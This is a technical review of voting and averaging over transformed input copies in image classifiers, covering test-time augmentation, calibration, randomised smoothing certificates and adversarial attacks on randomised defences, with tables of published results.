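The largest drop in accuracy with 50 copies is 31.6 points, for ResNet-18 on bowel tissue. According to the abstract, the loss grows with the number of copies, but in the results section it is largest with a single copy, and more copies recover part of it. In the first row, the transformation lowers accuracy by 37 points and combining the copies recovers about nine. Combining would have looked clearly successful if the baseline had been one transformed copy rather than the untransformed input.

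Medeiros attributes most of the accuracy loss to batch normalisation, a step in the two image networks that rescales internal signals using averages recorded during training. Transformed images produce different signals, so the recorded averages no longer fit. The evidence for this is mixed. When the system combined ten copies with the untouched image, re-estimating the averages from transformed images cut ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3, but it made the result on bowel tissue worse. A model without batch normalisation also lost 8.8 points on blood cells with 50 copies, nearly as much as ResNet-18's 10.0. The mismatch between training images and transformed copies therefore probably causes problems beyond batch normalisation.

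ResNet-18 classified 95.7% of the untouched blood-cell images correctly. Voting over 25 transformed copies lowered this to 90.1% when only brightness, contrast and blur changed, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both kinds of change. Accuracy rose in only one of the 12 pairings, by 1.6 points, for ResNet-18 on skin lesions, which have no natural orientation.

Including the untouched image helped most when there were few copies. With one copy, it cut the small network's loss on bowel tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten or more, the untouched image had only a small share of the votes, and the benefit faded. Giving it a fixed share of the weight avoids this, and Bai and colleagues give it half.

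### Right answers turned wrong

The method works better on ordinary photographs. Shanmugam and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet and on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, using their 30 fixed combinations of flips, crops and scales, and accuracy nearly always rose. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the labels that changed were wrong afterwards. If no label changed from one wrong class to another, about 3.5% of the images became right and nearly 2% became wrong.

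Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so voting can change the prediction for a photograph labelled "piano" that also shows a trombone. Zooming in hides size, which is one way to tell a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. Among the flowers, roses gained the most accuracy because crops keep their distinctive petal texture, while bougainvilleas lost the most because crops often cut out the white stamen that identifies them. Voting can therefore raise overall accuracy but lower it for particular classes, which matters if those classes are the important ones.

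These networks, unlike the medical ones, had trained on flipped and cropped images, which probably explains much of the contrast. But a transformation can help even if it wasn't used in training. In a larger set of 128 transformations, blur was consistently useful for networks trained only with flips and crops.

Shanmugam and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted average whose weights are learned. One version gives each transformation a single weight, and the other gives it a separate weight for every class. They fit the weights on 40% of each test set, use 10% to choose between the versions, and measure accuracy on the remaining half. The table gives some of the results in percent, with all averages taken over logits.

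| Images and network | Transformations | Untouched | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 | 30 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 30 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 30 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 128 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 73.2 |

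The weights helped most on flowers, where the system chose a separate weight for each class. With 1,000 classes, ImageNet had only about 25 labelled images per class for fitting, so the system chose one weight per transformation and gained almost nothing over the average. For every network on ImageNet, the learned weights excluded the versions with a 10% zoom, which fits the pattern of errors. In the last row, both the average and the learned weights were less accurate than using the untouched image alone. Weights can also save computation. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of the 128 transformations had a weight above zero, so the system could skip the rest.

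### Does an 80% vote share mean an 80% chance of being right?

A vote share is calibrated if it matches how often the leading answer is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates this with human annotators. If the leading answer has 60% of the votes on each of 20 questions, it should be right on 12 of them. If it has 80% on each of another 20 and is right on 15, its accuracy is 75%, slightly below its vote share.

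For transformed copies, nothing guarantees that the winner's vote share matches its chance of being right. In the two-class example at the start, a large vote gives the winner a share of about 90% on half the inputs and 60% on the other half. The winner is right on all of the first half and wrong on all of the second, so a 60% share in this example means almost no chance of being right.

The share also depends on the strength of the transformation. If the transformation is so weak that every copy votes like the untouched input, every winner has a share of 100%, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Stronger noise would lower the shares without making them a better indicator of the classifier's errors. Drawing more copies only makes the estimate of the share more precise. With 100 copies, an observed share of 80% has a sampling error of about plus or minus eight points, and with 10,000 the error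 is less than one point.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares vote share with accuracy for panels of language models. Vote share was often lower than accuracy on a set of trivia questions and a set of school mathematics problems, and often higher on a set designed around common misconceptions. It also varied with how the models communicated before voting. These models were not voting on transformed copies of one input, but the results show that a correction fitted to one task may fail on another.

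Averaged probabilities have a similar problem. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, studied networks that detect blood clots in the lungs and bleeding in the skull on CT scans. They ran each network on the original scan and 18 altered versions, made with six kinds of alteration at three strengths. To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten probability ranges, compared the average prediction with the actual frequency in each range, and averaged the gaps, weighting each range by its number of predictions.

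| Rule | Lung clots | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability on any version | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| Learned weight per version | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| Learned weight per kind, with blending | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Learned weight per version, with blending | 0.109 | 0.029 |

Blending mixes the prediction on the untouched scan, $p_0$, with the weighted average over the altered versions, $\hat{p}$:

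$$\tilde{p} = (1-\omega)\,p_0 + \omega\,\hat{p}.$$

The system learns the maximum $\omega$ from labelled scans. For each scan, it then lowers $\omega$ just enough to keep the class predicted from the untouched scan. The best method in the table does the same, except that it applies the full $\omega$, and so allows the class to change, when the top probability in $\hat{p}$ exceeds the top probability in $p_0$ by more than 0.10.

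This improved calibration, but the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones stayed about the same or fell slightly. For lung clots, the best method lowered the mean squared error from 0.231 to 0.185. That is still slightly worse than the error of about 0.182 that a system would get by ignoring the scan and always predicting 24%, the share of patients who had a clot. For bleeding in the skull, where the network was much better to begin with, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.074, compared with about 0.24 for always predicting the share of patients who had bleeding.

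A plain average can also worsen calibration, as it did slightly for bleeding in the skull. Medeiros found larger effects on the small medical images. Averaging cut ResNet-18's calibration error on skin lesions from 0.196 to 0.039, but raised the small network's error on blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136. Averaging tends to pull probabilities away from the extremes, which helps an overconfident classifier but harms one that is already well calibrated.

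### Checking a system on labelled inputs

A few hundred or a few thousand labelled inputs like those the system will receive are enough for a useful check. They should be separate from any used to choose the transformation or fit weights.

1. **Compare the vote with one run on the untouched input.** Record the accuracy on a single random copy too. The drop from the untouched input to one copy is the cost of the transformation, and the rise from one copy to many is what voting recovers.

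2. **Count the answers that change in each direction.** Suppose that voting on 5,000 inputs corrects 60 answers and spoils 40. The net gain is 0.4 percentage points, but a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 almost 6% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance. Listing the changes by class shows whether a few classes bear most of the losses.

3. **Plot accuracy against the number of copies.** It is enough to draw 101 copies of each input once, store the votes, and take random subsets of them for the smaller numbers. The plot should go up to the number of copies the system will use, because a rise from one copy to five doesn't rule out a later fall. Where the curve turns down, some inputs have a wrong modal class.

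4. **Plot accuracy against the winner's vote share.** Group the inputs by share and find how often the winner is right in each group. If winners with a share near 80% are right 95% of the time, then 95% is the figure to report for such a vote. A group of 100 inputs gives an accuracy that can be off by up to ten points, so the groups shouldn't be too small. The plot holds only for the same classifier, transformation and number of copies, and for inputs of the same kind.

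## What the vote margin proves about small changes to the input

A sufficiently small change to the input cannot overturn a clear lead in the vote. If 90% of an image's noisy copies are classified as six, a slightly different image has nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so six must still lead. Randomised smoothing proves this and gives an exact distance within which the winner cannot change.

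### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues measure a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 8/255 each.

Let $p_A$ be the modal class's vote probability under Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$, and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Their theorem is that the modal class stays the same for every input closer than

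$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This distance, the certified radius $R$, is zero when the two classes tie and grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1. The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works. It also holds if $p_A$ is replaced by a lower bound and $p_B$ by an upper bound, because both substitutions make $R$ smaller.

With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, if the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the vote probability $p_A$ is 0.9, then $R = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

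### Why a straight boundary is the worst case

Suppose one of two classes, A, has 90% of the votes, and an attacker shifts the input by a distance $d$. The noisy copies keep the same spread but have a new centre, so some copies become more likely and others less. How much more or less likely a copy becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of the shift.

The vote probability doesn't determine which copies vote for A, so the proof uses the arrangement in which A loses the most probability after the shift. There, A gets the 90% of copies that lie furthest in the direction opposite the shift, and B gets the rest. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat and perpendicular to the shift. Any other arrangement that gives A 90% would replace some of A's copies with ones further forward, where the shift removes less probability or adds more, so A would keep a larger share.

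The flat boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input, so after the shift A still gets at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. At noise 0.25, a share of 90% can fall to 68% after a shift of 0.2, and reaches 50% at 0.32. With more classes, the same argument shows that a rival's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. The two limits meet when $d = R$.

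The bound is tight. For any shift longer than $R$, some classifier has exactly these vote probabilities at the original input but a different modal class after the shift, so the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If the classifier has a flat boundary, $R$ is the exact distance to it. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so its answer may hold well beyond the certified radius.

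### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_A$ from votes with a procedure named CERTIFY:

1. Draw a small number of copies, usually 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger number, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's vote probability. The chance that the bound is above the true value is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
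4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second draw must use new samples because a class chosen for its many votes in one draw tends to have an inflated vote share in that draw. If the small first draw picks the wrong candidate, the procedure usually abstains, because only the most likely class can have a true vote probability above one half.

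CERTIFY needs far more copies than PREDICT, which only has to identify the leading class. Large radii require a vote probability very close to 1, and showing that takes many votes. Even if all $n$ copies vote for the same class, the lower bound on that probability is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, which caps the radius.

| Copies, all voting for one class | Lower bound on vote probability | Largest radius at noise 0.25 |
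|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

### What the one-half threshold loses

CERTIFY bounds only the candidate class's probability and assumes that every other vote could belong to a single rival. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) points out that this tests whether the class keeps a majority, although it needs only a plurality to win.

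Suppose the true vote probabilities are 0.45 for A and 0.20 for the runner-up, with the rest spread over other classes. At noise 0.25 the theorem gives a radius of 0.09, but CERTIFY abstains however many copies it draws, because A has no majority.

Bounding the runner-up separately recovers this radius. Voráček notes that an upper bound computed from the highest count among the other classes is enough. If chance puts the wrong class in second place, its count is at least as high as the true runner-up's, so the bound is still safe. The failure probability is divided between the two bounds. With 45,000 and 20,000 votes out of 100,000, the bounds are about 0.445 and 0.204, and the radius is 0.086.

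Bounding the runner-up's probability separately can also enlarge the radius when the winning class has a majority. If the winner has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.1, assigning all the remaining probability to a single rival gives a radius of 0.06, while using the runner-up's actual probability gives 0.19.

On real images, the benefit has been small. Däubener and colleagues used 1,000 copies to identify the runner-up before bounding its probability, and used CERTIFY's assumption when second place was unclear. They could identify a runner-up in about 30% of cases, and certified accuracy rose only slightly. Their rule gives up the gain when two classes compete for second place, but Voráček's version keeps it.

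### Discarded copies still count

Some systems discard the copies on which the classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting the vote shares among the remaining copies into the formula can give a false radius.

The proof uses the chance that a random copy is both kept and classified as A. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and A gets 90% of the votes from those it keeps. A's chance is then 0.09, and if B gets the other kept votes, its chance is 0.01. At noise 0.25, these chances give a valid radius of 0.12. Using A's 0.9 share of the kept votes instead would wrongly give 0.32.

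In a simple counterexample, the inputs are single numbers and the noise has strength 1. The classifier votes for class 0 below −1 and for class 1 above 1, and votes in between are discarded because it isn't confident there. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the kept votes, which gives a supposed radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the two classes' probabilities over all copies, 0.184 and 0.136, gives the correct radius of exactly 0.1.

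The same fault appears in released software. Khilji and colleagues found that the answer changed inside radii computed from the copies kept by the confidence filter of a system named AuditVotes.

The correction changes the certificate but not the answer. It counts discarded copies in the total and bounds the winner and its rivals separately, since the winner may have far less than half of all copies. The uncorrected formula is safe if the kept copies form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two kept copies would also be kept. A confidence filter generally doesn't meet this condition, because it removes the uncertain region between two confident ones.

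### How much accuracy can be certified

Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test inputs for which the procedure returns the correct class with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for 500 ImageNet photographs in 2019, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Standard accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs.

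| Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best noise strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise. At noise 0.25, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 1. But stronger noise hides more of the image, so standard accuracy falls.

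More recent figures at a radius of 0.5 are not much higher. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, measured 47.6% for a ResNet-50 with 2,000 copies, and 51.6% with 10,000 copies for a larger vision transformer that classifies each copy after another network removes the noise. Both measurements used noise of 0.5, which is stronger than the best choice for the ResNet at this radius. Training matters too. Däubener and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, and certified 55.6% at a radius of 0.6, compared with 48.6% for the network from Cohen and colleagues.

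A single noise strength is a compromise between images that tolerate a lot of noise and images that don't. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the strength for each image. An attacker's change to the image could also change the chosen strength, but the theorem assumes that the strength stays fixed. They therefore use one smoothed network to choose the strength and certify that choice, then a second to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate uses half of the allowed failure probability.

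The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues report ImageNet gains over earlier work of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5.

### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

Stopping early, as in Voráček's method, uses fewer copies and keeps the guarantee for each input, but it still takes hundreds or thousands of copies. Several methods from 2026 reduce the number much further by predicting the result of the vote.

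Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the vote shares of an image's noisy copies from the unaltered image. They compare these predictions with real votes on a separate set of images to set a safety margin, which they subtract from the predicted share of the leading class. One run of the second network replaces 10,000 noisy copies. On four image collections, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10, for example, it was 70.3%, compared with 70.9% for ordinary sampling.

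RRISE's guarantee is much weaker than CERTIFY's. CERTIFY has a failure probability of 0.1% for every input, wherever it comes from. RRISE's failure probability is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images, and the main tests allowed 25% for both RRISE and the sampling methods it was compared with. The failures could be concentrated on one kind of image, and the average doesn't cover images that an attacker has already altered, because they don't come from that source.

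The radius applies to the vote over noisy copies, but the deployed system returns the second network's answer. A small change to the image could alter that answer without changing the vote.

The method also needs extra computation upfront, because it must be trained on real votes for many images. Park and colleagues estimate that the later savings make up for this after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs compared with full sampling, and on CIFAR-10 after about 200,000 compared with methods that stop early.

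Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, still chooses the class by vote, but over only 50 copies. It then runs one more noisy copy and approves the answer if the classifier's score for that class is above a threshold. They set the threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and choosing a value that approves few enough images that fail the certificate. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, in percent.

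| Radius | Ordinary smoothing, 2,000 copies | ProxC, 51 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.50 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

ProxC limits false approvals, where the system approves an answer that an attacker has changed, to 5% of all inputs. This limit covers altered images if the originals resemble the calibration images, so it gives more protection against an attacker than RRISE does. But 5% of all inputs can be a large share of the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of images, so the limit would allow about one approval in six to be false. The estimated false approval rate in that test was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. ProxC can also send the images it rejects to the full certificate. At a radius of 0.14, this procedure takes 829 copies on average instead of 2,000.

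In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network by a linear function around the input instead of running it on noisy copies. They calculate how noise would spread the logits, fit a simple probability distribution to the resulting softmax outputs, and compute the usual confidence bound from 100,000 samples of that distribution. This cut the time to certify an ImageNet photograph from 123.5 seconds to 10.8.

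The confidence bound is valid for the fitted distribution, which can be very different from the real vote. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5 and networks trained without noise, real sampling gave the correct class and a positive radius for 8.4% of images, while the approximation did so for 85.4%. With 100,000 real copies, sampling error can explain very little of that difference, so for most of these images the claimed majority almost certainly doesn't exist. The paper's theoretical error bound doesn't fix this, because it assumes the linear approximation holds. The method may be useful as a quick estimate for some networks, but it doesn't prove that its radii hold for the real vote.

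Some specially built networks can certify predictions without sampling. The best of these in the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, LipNeXt, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.14 with a single run. Ordinary smoothing with a ResNet-50 certifies 56.1% at the same radius.

### Certified mistakes and forced abstentions

The proof protects the winning class even if that class is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and votes for the same class 75% of the time. Every input gets a certificate with a radius of about 0.17 at a noise level of 0.25, yet most of the answers are wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore a better measure than the share of inputs that receive a certificate.

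An attacker who cannot change the modal class may still be able to make the system abstain. Suppose A has 90% of the votes at noise 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.32. A shift of 0.31 can reduce A's share to 52% in the worst case. The theorem guarantees that A is still the modal class, but PREDICT with 1,000 copies would abstain about 99% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the modal class keeps a clear lead. In this example, A keeps at least 60% of the votes for any shift up to 0.26. With that share, PREDICT would abstain in only about one run in a thousand. A system that needs to avoid abstentions should therefore report 0.26 instead of 0.32.

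Däubener and colleagues address a related attack that makes the classifier itself uncertain. They treat "uncertain" as an extra class and certify a radius within which confident votes for the original class remain the most common result. For a network trained on adversarial examples, adding this class lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.6 only from 55.6% to 55.1%. Within the certified radius, the most common result can still lead by very little, so PREDICT could abstain here too.

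### Are certificates a form of security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet amount to security and may provide "security theater". Their main objection is that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked. The radius measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and an altered input has a radius too. If an attacker turns a six into an image whose noisy copies are classified as five 90% of the time, the system certifies "five" with a radius of 0.32.

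They also warn that published radii can help an attacker by showing where a search for adversarial examples would be futile, so they advise showing radii only to trusted users. Another concern is that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards.

As Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the system certifies the image it receives, which may already be altered. Suppose that an attacker can shift an image by at most 0.25, and that the received image has a certified radius of 0.32. The original image is then within the certified radius, so the vote gives both images the same class. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place, but it does show that any attack within the limit had no effect on the answer. If the received image is an altered six certified as "five", and the vote gave the original a different class, then the attacker must have moved the image by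 at least 0.32.

This answers the main objection when the attacker's limit is known. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is then constant but reply that it may still be wrong. That is true, but the error would then come from the classifier, not the attack. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can set a realistic limit for the attacker.

Smoothing can certify only small changes to photographs. An ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Changing each by one brightness level out of 255 would be invisible to most people, yet the change has a length of about 1.5. In the 2019 results, certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2. Rotating the photograph slightly or moving it by a few pixels can produce a much longer change, though a person would see the same picture. An attacker who only has to avoid notice can therefore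 often go beyond the certified radius. The guarantee is more useful when something other than human eyesight limits the change, such as a sensor's known maximum error.

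## Voting as a defence against an adversary who knows about it

Many voting systems have no certificate. Their designers test them by altering images to fool the classifier and measuring how often the system is still right. The measured accuracy depends on how strong the attack is, and researchers have repeatedly lowered the accuracy reported for random transformations by using stronger attacks.

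### The case for many transformations

Xie and colleagues rely on random resizing to spoil an attacker's changes, and Guo and colleagues on random crops. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak defences. Its system, BaRT, has 25 kinds of alteration, including blur, noise, swirls and colour changes. For each copy, it picks several alterations at random, gives them random settings, and applies them in random order. An attacker would need a single change that works against a huge number of combinations, and Raff and colleagues argue that such a change may not exist.

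They supported this by measuring the steps of an attack. Such attacks alter the image in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Without transformations, successive steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. With ten transformations, it was 0.016, so the direction of each step was almost unrelated to that of the one before. We would expect this if no single change to the image worked, but also if a good change existed and the attacker's estimates of the gradient were too poor to find it.

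### A fixed rule is a fixed target

The attacker can't know which copies the system will draw, but may know the transformation distribution and can then draw similar copies. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses such copies to look for the change that does most harm on average. If $y$ is the correct class and $\ell$ measures the classifier's error on one copy, the attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

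$$\max_{d(x,x') \leq \rho} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(T(x'), y)\right].$$

Each copy is random, but the average output over all possible copies of an input is fixed, and so is the modal class. The attacker therefore only needs to find an altered input whose modal class is wrong. The attacker can use average probabilities or logits as a smooth stand-in for the vote.

Drawing more copies makes the system's output more predictable, including to an attacker. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is wrong on 55% of the copies of an altered image. The attack then succeeds 55% of the time against a system that uses one copy, and 99.9% of the time against a vote over 1,001. If the classifier is wrong on 45% of the copies, the same vote lowers the attack's success rate from 45% to 0.1%.

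Voting has a clear advantage over classifying a single copy when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of copies, an attacker who submits an image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success against a single-copy system, but an 11% chance against a vote over 11 copies. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that testing a random defence on a single draw underestimates the risk from resubmission.

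### A model in which voting undoes the defence

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao and colleagues use a simple model to argue that voting can cancel any protection the randomness gave. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the number's sign to choose the class, and an attacker can move each input by up to 1.

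The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to the input. This pushes many inputs from the negative class above zero, so accuracy falls. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, which corrects for the average shift but not for the spread. A vote over many copies then removes the effect of the spread. The copies of an input $x$ centre on $x + 1$, so most lie above the new threshold exactly when $x$ is positive, and the vote returns the sign of $x$, as the undefended classifier did.

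Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Right under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
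| Vote over many copies | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(One line of the paper's appendix gives 67.7% instead of 70.4%, but the formula gives 70.4%.)

The classifier gets half of all inputs right under attack at every stage, even though the random shift seems to raise robustness by 11 points. The shift caused errors before the attack began, so the attacker had fewer correct answers to change.

The exact tie at 50% depends on the attacker's limit being 1. With a limit of 0.5, the retrained classifier with one random copy is right on 63.8% of inputs under attack, and the undefended classifier on 69.1%. With a limit of 2, the retrained classifier does better, at 24.0% compared with 15.9%. The vote matches the undefended classifier at every limit.

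This result holds only if a single threshold separates two classes, the noise has the same symmetric spread for every input, retraining exactly offsets the shift, and the number of votes is large. It fails, for example, if a class is too narrow for the noise. The model therefore proves only that random transformations can fail to add any robustness, not that they always fail.

It doesn't refute randomised smoothing either. Suppose the noise has strength 1 and mean 0. At the input 1.5, the positive class gets 93.3% of the votes, and the certified radius is 1.5, exactly the distance to the threshold. The certificate is correct, but the undefended classifier is just as robust. With enough copies, smoothing would certify the correct class at a radius of 1 for 50% of inputs, the same share that the classifier gets right under attack. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing is still a valid way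 to certify the robustness a decision already has.

They also tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a system that took a vote over noisy copies of each image. They attacked the system before and after its network was trained further on noisy images, trying to make it return one particular class.

| Noise strength | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
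|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before the extra training, the attack almost never worked at the three higher noise levels, but the network was barely better than guessing among ten classes. Training made the network useful but also easier to attack, as the one-dimensional model predicts. But after training, the attack succeeded less often as the noise increased, even with voting, and the model does not predict this. A stronger attack might narrow the difference, but certificates for networks trained on noise show the same trade-off.

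### What better attacks did to the reported accuracy

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to reduce the accuracy of the random-crop and random-resizing defences to zero. Their attack on each defence used 30,000 gradient computations. Gao and colleagues repeated these attacks, and attacks on three other defences, without averaging over copies. Using one random copy per step, they reached a 99.0% success rate against the crops with 1,000 gradient computations and 100% against resizing with 200. Against the other three defences, which don't transform the input at random, success rates were between 96.1% and 100%.

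An attack that takes many small steps uses a new random copy at each step, so the randomness averages out. Averaging over several copies within each step also helps once there is more randomness. On ImageNet, with noise of 0.5 and a total of 1,000 gradient computations, averaging over ten copies per step raised a targeted attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%.

Defences with a wider range of transformations lasted longer. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence that averages probabilities, tuned its transformations to make it as robust as they could, and then attacked it in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and on CIFAR-10.

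| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Stronger attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack is a widely used package of four attacks for classifiers without randomness. It usually stops attacking an image after the first wrong answer, but in a random system that answer may be due to chance and not recur with fresh copies. The strongest attack has the same aim as standard EOT but estimates the gradient with less noise and uses the estimates more efficiently. Anyone who had stopped testing at standard EOT would have reported that the defence kept most of its accuracy on photographs.

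Sitawarin and colleagues also rebuilt BaRT. Some of its transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the gradients of those networks. The rebuilt system classified 52.3% of attacked photographs correctly when the attack used this method, but only 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they exist. Some of the imitations were poor. The network that imitated cropping, for instance, could not move pixels far enough. Bad estimates of the gradient therefore probably caused, at least in part, the nearly unrelated steps that Raff and colleagues observed.

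The defence tuned by Sitawarin and colleagues had some effect, since the same attacks reduced an ordinary network to 0% accuracy on both sets of images. But two networks trained on adversarial examples, with no randomness, did better, with accuracies of 37.1% and 33.2% on the photographs and 45.3% and 46.9% on CIFAR-10.

### When the combining rule hides the weakness

A complicated rule for combining outputs can make a system look robust by making its gradient hard to follow. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, gives a network a single input made up of noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes the third-highest score for each class.

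In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system using its designers' code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial images for this simplified system, and tested them on the original. This change alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%, compared with 54% under a basic attack. Averaging over the randomness and running the attack for longer reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

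Adversarial images made without CrossMax worked better against the full system than images made against the full system directly. CrossMax had therefore mainly made it harder for the attack to find effective images, and was not the source of the robustness.

### Diffusion purification under a vote

More recent defences transform the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The system adds noise to the input to mask the adversarial change, and the model then removes the noise step by step. Each run gives a different purified copy. These systems usually classify a single copy, as the best-known one, DiffPure, does.

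Gao and colleagues could not test DiffPure properly in 2022 because attacking a batch of eight small images took several hours. They argued in their appendix that DiffPure still fits their model, because adding noise corresponds to the random shift and removing it corresponds to retraining. They also suspected that DiffPure's designers had used too few attack steps to test it.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected faults in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the purifier. It also tested a vote over purified copies. The table gives the results for DiffPure and a related purifier, GDMP, with 10 copies on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

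| Images and purifier | Vote, no attack | Vote, under attack | Every copy right, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 91.0% | 39.5% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.2% | 16.8% | 7.0% |
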